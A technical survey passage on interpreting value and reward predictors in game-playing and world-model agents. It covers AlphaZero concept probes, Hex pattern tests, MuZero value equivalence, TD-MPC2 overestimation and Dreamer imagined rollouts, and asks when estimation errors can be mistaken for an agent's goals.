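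A more direct way to check for unfamiliar inputs is to train several critics and see where they disagree. *CARE-VI* (2026) describes disagreement as a widely used proxy for uncertainty about value, and converts it into error bounds before comparing actions. It also sets a minimum level of uncertainty, which is necessary because critics trained on the same data can share a mistake and agree on a wrong value. The method's error model passed all its statistical checks in controlled simulations with normally distributed errors, but these results provide little evidence about how well the bounds would hold in an environment that had changed since training.

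### Telling an error from a preference

To tell apart two candidate goals, such as the coin and the end of the level, a researcher must put them in different places. This creates an unfamiliar state, where value estimates are least reliable. A high value in such a state may reflect a proxy that the critic learned in training, or just poor extrapolation.

KataGo's behaviour suggests that it misjudges vulnerable loops rather than likes building them. Its value estimate drops sharply once it detects the coming capture, and with more search it often finds the move that saves the group. A CoinRun critic has no search to correct it, but a researcher can run many episodes from the altered state and compare the average return with the estimate. A large gap shows that the estimate is wrong about reward, but not why it is wrong.

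Repeating the training might help answer that question. If the high value is an accident of extrapolation, critics from different runs should put it in different places, whereas a proxy that the training data favour should reappear. But this test can mislead, because separately trained networks sometimes make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues' loop attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that even the best humans almost never beat.

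When an agent uses value estimates to choose its actions, errors in those estimates are especially easy to mistake for goals. The Hopper agent that learned from expert records steered towards movements to which its critic had assigned high values without good evidence. The other Hopper experiment suggests that this apparent preference would have faded if the agent had been able to try the movements and learn from the results. With a pessimistic critic, a low value in a new state may look like an aversion when it is only the penalty for missing data.

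## Human concepts inside the value networks of chess, Go and Hex programs

AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of a game, not the pieces a player has. Chess is therefore a good place to study what it means when a value estimate depends heavily on a feature such as having more pieces than the opponent.

### AlphaZero's network and how to probe it

The network receives a chess position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. Some grids mark where each type of piece stands, in the current position and the seven before it, and others hold facts such as castling rights. Twenty blocks of layers process this input in sequence. Each block adds its result to the activations it received, so earlier information can remain alongside new calculations. The last block feeds the policy head, which gives the move probabilities, and the value head. According to *Chess AI*, the value head's training target is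 −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win, however long the game took.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained an AlphaZero network for a million steps and saved versions of it along the way. They studied the network without its tree search, so their findings concern its initial assessment of a position, not the move AlphaZero would choose after searching.

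To look for a concept, they needed a formula that gives the amount of it in any position. They took some formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates positions by adding up hand-written scores. These include scores for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and space. They also wrote 116 formulas of their own, for example for whether a player still has both bishops. For king safety, the procedure goes like this:

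1. Take 100,000 positions from human games and calculate Stockfish's king safety score for each.
2. Run one saved version of the network on these positions and record the activations after one block.
3. Fit a linear probe that predicts the score from the activations, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to 0.
4. Test the probe on 30,000 other positions. The measure is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.
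5. Repeat this for every block and every saved version.

The resulting grid of scores shows where in the network, and when in training, a concept becomes readable. Two edges of the grid serve as controls, one using the raw input and the other the untrained network. A third control, with random labels, scored zero everywhere.

### Which concepts the probes could decode

For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. In later checkpoints, it rose quickly over the network's first ten or so blocks and then levelled off. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in a longer preprint with the same title, report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from 64,000 steps onwards. Accuracy for one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, kept rising through the whole network. Detecting that threat requires working out a move the opponent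 could make, so the network apparently looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

Almost no concept could be reconstructed perfectly, and some, mostly to do with pawns, could hardly be reconstructed at all. A poor reconstruction doesn't always mean the network lacks the information. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that represents a threat to the queen at the queen's square. The queen may stand on any of 64 squares, so a probe limited to a few weights will cover the most likely squares and miss the rest.

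Other concepts were easier to decode from early blocks than from later ones. After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later blocks. Linear probes could not decode its imbalance score, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, from the last block at all. Either the network uses this information early and then discards it, or it keeps the information in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

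In 12 of its largest errors, the probe for Stockfish's total score rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12, usually midway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to account for the capture. If so, the probe made these errors because the network contained information that the human formula left out.

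### Predicting the value from human concepts

To relate the concepts to the value output, McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and tried to predict that output from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the amount of one concept in the position, and each w is that concept's weight. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the value head ends with the same function. For each saved version of the network, the researchers chose the weights that minimized the average gap between v̂ and the real output over 100,000 positions.

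The first regression used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values chess teachers use, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns and a queen nine. The second regression used six Stockfish scores, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights could be compared. The table lists the weights alongside changes in AlphaZero's play.

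| Training steps | Weights in the regressions | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None differs significantly from 0 | All opening moves about equally likely |
| 2,000 | Material and space become significant | Little change |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility become significant | Little change until about 25,000 |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially | Standard openings take over between 25,000 and 60,000 |
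| 128,000 | Piece weights are near conventional values | Openings change more slowly |

The weight on imbalance stayed close to zero apart from a brief rise, which is consistent with the probes not detecting imbalance in the last block.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, looked at games between saved versions before he had seen these results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he saw was in king safety. The regression weights grew in the same order, material before king safety. This agreement connects the regression to how the program played, but the support is loose because human beginners learn in much the same order and an expert may be inclined to see it.

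#### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the first regression gives a pawn a weight of 0.2 and a knight 0.6. A player has one more knight than the opponent but two fewer pawns. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the predicted value is tanh(0.2) = 0.20. If the network's output is 0.60, the residual, the part that the regression doesn't explain, is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

Suppose the opponent's king is exposed. We add king safety to the regression with a weight of 0.5 and leave the other weights unchanged. The player is one standard deviation better off on king safety, so the prediction becomes tanh(0.7) = 0.60 and the residual disappears.

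Any other feature that goes with an exposed king in these positions, such as a lead in active pieces, might have closed the gap just as well, so this result doesn't show that the network calculates king safety. A remaining residual is no easier to interpret, because the regression can't separate its possible causes. It may come from a human concept missing from the list, or from something that players have no name for. It may also come from an interaction, since a weighted sum can't express that an extra knight matters more when it stands near the enemy king. Or the value head may be wrong about the position.

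The weights also don't show how large the residuals usually are. Two networks could have identical weights even if the six concepts explained nearly all of one network's output and only half of the other's. McGrath and colleagues give the weights in their main text but no score for the overall fit.

#### What the weights describe

Stockfish's concepts overlap, so the regression can split the weight between them in more than one way. For example, a player with an extra queen leads in material and usually in mobility too. The coin and the wall in CoinRun were hard to separate for the same reason. The weights also depend on the positions used, which came from human games that AlphaZero never saw in training.

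A more basic difficulty is that the final weights may reflect chess as much as they reflect AlphaZero. Regressing a perfect table of the correct result for every position on piece counts would also give a rook more weight than a knight, because an extra rook wins more games, even though a table has no preferences. Any accurate forecaster of chess results should produce roughly similar weights, regardless of its internal workings or goals. The changes in the weights during training are more informative about the network, because the rules of chess stayed the same.

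### Testing whether a program uses a concept

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour to study an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible.

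The researchers chose nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained probes to tell them apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board by one fixed rule, which preserves the information but destroys the patterns. The probes did better on the real boards, by a margin that varied with the pattern.

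For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built boards on which the program loses unless it uses the pattern correctly. For instance, the opponent plays into a bridge, and the program must answer in the other cell. By the end of training, the program could use all seven patterns that help a player connect. Its results on these tests began to improve before the probe results did. They think the search found the right moves first, and the network then learned the patterns by imitating the search.

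The other two patterns concern cells that aren't worth filling. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. In a captured cell, the opponent's move achieves nothing because the player has a reply that makes the cell dead. Probes could detect both patterns, but less well than the others. At the end of training, the program still filled such cells in about a quarter of the tests.

Lovering and colleagues suggest that the training target, rather than a gap in understanding, may explain why AlphaZero is slow to finish games it has already won. The target is 1 for any win, however many moves it takes. In one position where the program had already secured its connection, most moves had values above 0.98, and it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. MoHex, an older program, finishes such games promptly because its programmers wrote a rule for it. With a discount of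 0.99 per move, a win three moves later would have been worth 0.97 instead of 1, and training would have favored faster wins.

In this case the value estimates are a good guide to the program's behaviour. They are nearly the same for all the winning moves, and the program, whose search relies on them, behaves as if it doesn't matter which one it plays. Someone who assumed that a strong player would try to finish the game would wrongly conclude that the program had not learned how. For the same reason, the tests for the other seven patterns had to put the program at risk of losing. When the researchers removed that risk, the program passed the tests less often, because it could win by a longer route.

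These tests don't show that the program relies on the information the probes decoded, because Lovering and colleagues did not alter the activations for a bridge and check whether the play changed. In each of the forced tests, the opponent is also about to win and the program has to prevent it. A program with a general ability to interrupt nearly finished chains might do well without distinguishing a bridge from the larger patterns.

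AlphaGo may have been similarly indifferent in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, when commentators called its move 167 slack. Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have had nothing to gain from a sharper move, because it considered only the chance of winning and not the margin. Some Go programs have a more serious weakness with ladders, which can decide a game. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, often right across the board. ELF OpenGo's developers noted that their program had only partly mastered ladders. A ladder may take dozens of moves to play out, so a search that stops early has to rely on the network's evaluation of it, as KataGo's search did with its vulnerable loops.

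### Concepts that nobody supplied

Probing finds only what researchers already have a formula for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without human labels. They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations and find it from AlphaZero's own search:

1. The search from a position produces a best line of play and several worse lines that AlphaZero rejected.
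2. The researchers record the network's activations after each move of these lines.
3. An optimizer finds a vector with as few non-zero entries as possible that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step. For plans that avoid something, the score has to be lower.

A line counts as better or worse according to the search's value estimates and how often the search visited it. The vectors therefore separate plans that AlphaZero rates higher from those it rates lower. The researchers looked for these vectors in the last block of the shared body and in the policy head.

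Many such vectors are useless, for example because they fit only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. Before training, this student chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from human games could reconstruct the vectors too well, which suggested that the concepts weren't new. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

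Students trained on a concept's positions learned considerably more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the concept-trained students also improved more on the random positions, so some of the selected positions may be good teaching material regardless of the concept they share.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

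| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and mention that the first round may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The grandmasters may therefore have learned what an AlphaZero puzzle is like, rather than 13 separate ideas. Few world champions are available to recruit, but a comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions, like the one for the student networks, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

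### Whether AlphaZero wants material

One of the puzzles is relevant to the weights from the regressions. White gives up the queen, worth nine pawns by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six, with no immediate gain. AlphaZero continues developing its pieces, and White stands better because an earlier move provoked a weakness near Black's king. Without that weakness, White would be lost. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, discusses a quieter example in which AlphaZero is a pawn down and prioritizes gaining space over winning the pawn back.

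A program that pursued material for its own sake should avoid trades that lose material. AlphaZero's value output gives material a large weight because material usually helps to win, and its search finds the positions where it doesn't. Schut and colleagues describe the best possible result as the terminal goal of every plan, and capturing a piece or controlling more of the board as an instrumental goal that is useful only in some positions.

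The shape of the value function supports the same conclusion, because an extra pawn adds almost nothing to the value once a win is nearly certain. With the invented weight of 0.2 per pawn, an extra pawn raises the value of a level position from 0 to 0.20. If the weighted sum is already 2, the same pawn raises the value only from 0.964 to 0.976.

A large positive weight on being ahead in material is a poor sign that a program was rewarded for capturing pieces, and in some positions it is evidence against this. Value includes only future rewards. If the opponent had only a king left, a program rewarded for each capture would have a value of 0 because there would be nothing more to capture. AlphaZero's value would be close to 1 in the same position if it had enough pieces left to force checkmate.

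Strong preferences between moves can mislead in the same way. McGrath and colleagues compared how four networks, trained in separate runs for the same goal, handled the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening in which Black has two main replies that experts today consider about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave nearly as high a probability to the other reply.

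To test whether a chess program pursues material, a researcher would need positions in which capturing a piece gives up a win. A choice between a capture and an immediate checkmate isn't enough, because if both moves win, a program with no reason to hurry might take the piece, just as the Hex program filled dead cells. If the program makes a losing capture, the researcher should let it search for longer. Longer searches often corrected KataGo's misjudgements, but a program that pursued material would still take the piece.

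## Reward and value predictors in agents that learn a world model

AlphaZero can search ahead because its programmers gave it the rules of the game. An agent that controls a robot or plays from a video screen usually has no such rules, so some agents learn a world model from experience. These models include a reward predictor, which estimates the immediate reward of a real or imagined step. MuZero uses its reward predictor when choosing actions, while Dreamer uses its reward predictor only in training.

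### MuZero's three networks

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero. It matched AlphaZero in all three board games without knowing their rules, and it also set a new record across 57 Atari games. It has three networks:

- The representation network h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers: s₀ = h(observations).
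- The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- The prediction network f gives action probabilities and a value for any hidden state: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ).

Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first observation and then applies the dynamics network to the next five recorded actions. The networks get no new observations during these five unrolled steps. At each step, the loss compares three predictions with their targets:

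loss = Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)]

Here u is the reward the agent received, and π is the share of the search's visits that went to each action. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. The reward predictor therefore learns only from real rewards, but in Atari the value output also learns from MuZero's own estimates and can pick up their errors.

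### How the search uses the predictions

Before each action, MuZero runs 50 simulations in Atari and 800 in board games. One simulation goes like this:

1. Starting from the current hidden state, the search moves down the tree of actions it has already explored. In each state it takes the action with the highest score, Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
2. When it reaches an action it hasn't tried, the dynamics network computes the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction network evaluates that state.
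3. The search adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the value at its end, G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡvₗ. It averages this total, counted from the appropriate step, into the Q of each action on the path.

P(s, a) is the policy prior, the probability that the prediction network gives to the action. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action in that state, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. MuZero rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action according to the visit counts, so it is more likely to pick one that the search visited often.

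Suppose the search has tried one action 12 times and another 4 times. The first has a Q of 0.5 and a prior of 0.8, and the second has a Q of 0.6 and a prior of 0.2. Their scores are 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81 and 0.6 + 0.20 = 0.80, so the next simulation takes the first action even though its Q is lower.

The prior matters even more for actions that the search hasn't tried, because their Q starts at 0. An untried action with a prior of 1 per cent still scores only about 0.36 at the 800th simulation. If another action has kept a Q of 0.5 throughout, the search never tries the unlikely one, however large a reward the dynamics network would have predicted for it. Forecasting MuZero's choice therefore requires the prior as well as the predicted rewards and values.

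MuZero's search takes every reward and value in the tree from its networks, whereas AlphaZero's search takes the result of a finished game from the rules. Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's can also continue past the end of the game.

### Value equivalence and the meaning of hidden states

The training aims for value equivalence, which means that from the same real starting state, the total reward the model predicts for a course of action should match the total the environment would give. None of the three losses requires a hidden state to resemble the screen or the board. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a more exact definition by Grimm and colleagues. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the correct Bellman update (expected reward plus discounted next value, over one or more steps) for every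 pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Many different models meet this condition. Suppose an environment contains two corridors that differ only in wallpaper colour, and the colour never affects the reward. A value-equivalent model can use the same hidden states for both. If we scrambled the numbers in every hidden state by a reversible rule and adjusted the networks to match, all the predictions would stay the same. A researcher therefore can't assume that a hidden state records what was on the screen, or that one of its numbers means the same thing in two separately trained agents.

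This freedom makes it harder to learn about an agent's goals. If a lamp always stood in the rewarded cell during training, a value-equivalent model can predict reward without representing the lamp and the cell separately. When a researcher moves the lamp, the hidden state may match neither the old layout nor the new one, in which case it is unclear what a high predicted reward refers to.

### Errors away from the agent's own behaviour

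MuZero's training only partly achieves value equivalence. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout. To test a model, they chose a state and a sequence of actions, then compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the environment gave. They did not use the value output in this comparison.

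The errors were close to zero for short sequences chosen by the agent's own policy. They grew steadily as the sequences got longer, even though the researchers tested no more steps than the models had unrolled in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models weren't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

Jinke He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training also evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later inaccurately. This error was clear in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and a model with it can't help a search find those better policies.

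To measure the effect on planning, the researchers gave every action the same prior in the search and replaced the value output with random continuations inside the model, so that only the model guided the search. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than a search with the real dynamics. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior restored, searching with the model beat using the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

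This is a harsher test than normal play, in which MuZero keeps its value output. Complete agents scored much better with search than without it in all three environments, but some of that benefit may come from the value output rather than the model. The experiment does show that the learned prior, besides saving time, keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found smaller reward errors along paths searched with the learned prior than along those searched without it.

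An investigator often wants to know what reward or value the agent predicts for an action it doesn't normally take, such as walking to a lamp in a new place. MuZero's predictions are least reliable for these actions. The errors may have little effect on behaviour, since the search rarely explores actions with a low prior.

### Decoding the hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make MuZero's hidden states visible by training it together with a decoder, an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. The table compares one agent trained with a decoder and one trained without in each of five games. It gives Elo ratings for the board games, with the agent without a decoder set at 1,000, and average scores for the other games.

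| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go on a 9-by-9 board | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect playing strength overall. The difference in Ms. Pac-Man is 21 per cent, but this could be chance because there was only one agent of each kind. The agents' hidden states may still differ, because the decoder's loss also trains the representation and dynamics networks. In the Atari games, the researchers gave this loss 25 times its basic weight and added another loss that aligns imagined states with real ones. The decoded pictures therefore show what MuZero retains when it is trained to retain the picture, and an ordinary MuZero may retain less.

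A decoded image can also omit information that the hidden state contains. The Breakout decoder often failed to draw the ball, even for hidden states computed directly from the screen, but an agent that scores 359 must have some information about where the ball is. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's reconstruction error.

The pictures became less accurate as the dynamics network predicted further ahead. In Go and Gomoku, they stayed close to the real board for several moves and were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, they stayed close to the real screen for five steps, the number used in training, and then deteriorated badly.

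Value estimates were sometimes more reliable than decoded images. Guei and colleagues drew a search tree from a Gomoku game in which Black was about to win. Some branches continued after Black's winning move, and their decoded boards were blurred because such positions never occur in play. The value estimates still correctly showed Black winning, even after an imagined move that also gave White five in a row. Across 500 games, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end of the game.

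The search also averages many values, which removes some of the errors. In Go, the error of a single value grew with the number of imagined steps, but the average over 15 or 30 successive steps was much more accurate because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the errors all went in the same direction.

Guei and colleagues describe this as planning that corrects inaccuracies, but they compared each imagined value with the value the same network gave the real position, not with the result of the game. Averaging therefore removed noise that came from imagining the position. If the network misjudges the real position, as KataGo misjudged its doomed loops, this comparison wouldn't show it.

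Longer searches can also reduce performance, as they did in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once the number of simulations reached the thousands. In Go and Gomoku, performance kept improving. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast between Go and Atari. In Go, searches 100 times longer than those in training worked as well with the learned model as with the real rules, but in Atari the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations.

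### Value errors in planners for simulated robots

TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling simulated robots, also plans with a learned model. At each step it samples many short sequences of actions and scores each one by its predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the last state, as MuZero does for a path. It carries out the first action of a plan based on the best sequences. A learned policy generates some of the sequences and supplies the action used to estimate the value of the last state.

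Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns that its learned policy actually collected over 100 episodes.

| Task | Size of the action (numbers to set at each step) | Error in the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

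All four errors are overestimates, and the last would make the estimate nearly 23 times the actual return. Offline agents make similar errors, but TD-MPC2 can act and learn from the results. Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the planner and the learned policy. Suppose the value estimate for a side room is far too high. A robot following the learned policy, which is trained to maximize estimated value, would walk into the room, receive nothing and generate data that correct the estimate. But the planner controls the robot, and if it predicts a good reward within a few steps elsewhere, it sends the robot there instead. The room's estimate stays too high, and training passes the high value on to earlier states. If the robot later starts where the planner predicts no better reward nearby, the planner sends it to the room.

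The planner can tolerate some errors of this kind. Lin and colleagues prove that looking H steps ahead multiplies the effect of value errors by at most γᴴ⁻¹, and they use this to explain why TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite large overestimates. But the guaranteed reduction is small for short plans. With three steps and γ = 0.99, it is about 2%. A more likely reason is that the planner only compares action sequences, so an overestimate common to all of them has no effect.

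Their remedy adds a term to the policy's training that favours actions the planner has taken. This greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks. The researchers noticed that the original agent made exaggerated movements while its values were too high, and that the new one moved cautiously. This fits the idea that the value errors affected its actions, although other effects of the new term could also explain the difference.

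The errors don't always go in this direction. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 clearly underestimated values when it trained without its planner, and gave nearly the same value to every episode. With the planner, it underestimated them by much less, perhaps because the planner explored more. So a reader can't correct the estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the value network estimates the learned policy's return, while the planner, which usually performs better, chooses the actions. When the planner does perform better, even a perfectly accurate estimate of the policy's return will be lower than the agent's return.

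### Dreamer's latent state and reward predictor

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Dreamer's approach background planning, because Dreamer uses its world model during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

DreamerV3 compresses each observation into a set of discrete codes, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary of what came before. From these two parts, which form the latent state, the world model reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. The reconstruction makes Dreamer easier to inspect than MuZero. Dreamer's latent states have to retain much of what is on the screen, including things that don't affect reward, and its decoder turns them back into images. A researcher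 can therefore watch an imagined sequence as a video and note which images have a high predicted reward. When Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent states, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction.

The reward predictor outputs a probability for each of a series of possible rewards, which range from −e²⁰ + 1 to e²⁰ − 1 and are spaced more widely the further they are from zero. The predicted reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by their probabilities. A probability of one in a billion on the highest reward, about 485 million, would add 0.49 to the average. A surprising prediction may therefore come from a tiny probability at the edge of the range, which the full distribution would show.

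### One reward error in an imagined rollout

DreamerV3 starts its imagined sequences, or rollouts, from recorded states. The actor chooses actions, the world model predicts up to 16 steps, and the reward predictor scores them. The actor and critic then learn from return estimates that the algorithm computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

Here r is the predicted reward of the step, c is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and v′ and R′ are the critic's value and the return estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, the critic's value represents the rewards after that point. The actor's advantage is R minus the critic's value for the current state. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second version, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn,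 so their training cannot change a wrong prediction at that stage.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes right, it reaches the exit on the sixth step and gets a reward of 1. If it goes left, it reaches an alcove on the third step, where a poster shows the exit. The alcove gives no reward, but the reward predictor treats the poster as the exit and outputs 0.8, and the world model predicts that the episode ends there. Let γ and λ both be 0.9. The critic starts with a value of 0 everywhere, as in DreamerV3.

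| Imagined step | Predicted reward | Real reward | Return estimate at first | Return estimate once the critic has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn left | 0 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.648 |
| 2. Walk on | 0 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.72 |
| 3. Enter the alcove | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first round, the return estimates for all three steps exceed the critic's values of 0, so the actor becomes more likely to take each of them. The critic trains toward the same estimates. Later it values the junction at 0.648 for turning left, compared with 0.9⁵ = 0.590 for going to the exit, and the actor learns to turn left. The error can now spread further than one rollout, because a sequence that stops just short of the alcove ends with the critic's inflated value. The actor therefore also learns to head for the alcove from more than 16 steps away.

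When the real robot turns left, it receives no reward, and training on the recorded episode lowers the reward predicted for the alcove. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on recorded sequences with their real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. The actor then has to unlearn the left turn in new rollouts. If training stopped before it did, the predictor could already predict the alcove's reward correctly while the actor still walked there.

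Hafner and colleagues found that randomly initialized reward predictors and critics could predict large rewards at the start of training, which delayed learning. They largely solved this by initializing the output layers' weights to zero.

### Dreamer 4 and errors without correction

The alcove error would last longer in Dreamer 4, which was trained to collect diamonds in Minecraft without ever playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The world model first learned to predict video. A reward head and a policy head then learned from the recordings, where the researchers had marked 20 kinds of event, each as a separate task with its own reward. Finally, the policy and a value head trained on imagined play, which the reward head scored, while the rest of the network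 stayed fixed.

In 1,000 test episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time, and found diamonds 0.7 per cent of the time. Training in imagination worked better than imitating the recordings, especially for the harder items. The reward head must therefore have been accurate enough to be useful, but these results don't show where it was wrong.

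Two features of Dreamer 4 change the effect of a reward error. First, the policy's training uses only the sign of the advantage, not its size. In the alcove example, a predicted reward of 0.8 would change the actor no more than one of 0.01 if the critic's values were still 0. An error that makes a negative advantage positive therefore does the same damage in one update whether it is small or large. Second, the policy is penalised for departing from the imitated human behaviour. If human players never entered the alcove, this penalty would limit how far the policy shifted towards entering it.

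The reward head may also correctly score an imagined event that wouldn't happen in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. If an imagined stone turned into a diamond, a high predicted reward would be correct for the imagined scene, but the policy could learn a useless action from it. They trained the video prediction on an ordinary sample of play, without the extra recordings of successes, because those could have caused such errors by making the imagined world too favourable.

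### What a predicted reward reveals in each agent

| Agent | When acting, the predicted reward | During training, the predicted reward | An error in it disappears when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Scores paths in the search | Affects the search that the policy network imitates | The agent takes the step and sees the real reward |
| TD-MPC2 | Scores sampled sequences | Affects which actions the planner records | The same, but value errors can survive where the planner doesn't go |
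| DreamerV3 | Has no effect | Trains the actor and critic | The agent takes the step and sees the real reward |
| Dreamer 4 | Has no effect | Trains the policy and value heads | Researchers add new recordings or let the agent play |

The entries for MuZero understate how much its policy network can do alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing actions from the policy network without search. Jinke He and colleagues cite earlier work by Hamrick and colleagues in which search improved trained agents little in most of the environments studied. The policy network has learned to imitate past searches, so its choices already reflect the rewards that MuZero predicted during training.

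This complicates an obvious experiment, in which a researcher raises the predicted reward for one imagined step and runs the search again. If MuZero changes its action, the prediction influenced the choice. If it doesn't, the prior may have kept the search from exploring that step, as in the example of the action with a prior of 1 per cent. Repeating the search with equal priors would distinguish the two cases, but it would also make the search explore states where the model is less accurate.

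Once a Dreamer agent is trained, the same edit can't change its actions. The researcher would have to retrain the actor in imagination, once with the original predictor and once with the edited one, and compare the results. For Dreamer 4 this would require no new gameplay, since that stage trains only the policy and value heads.

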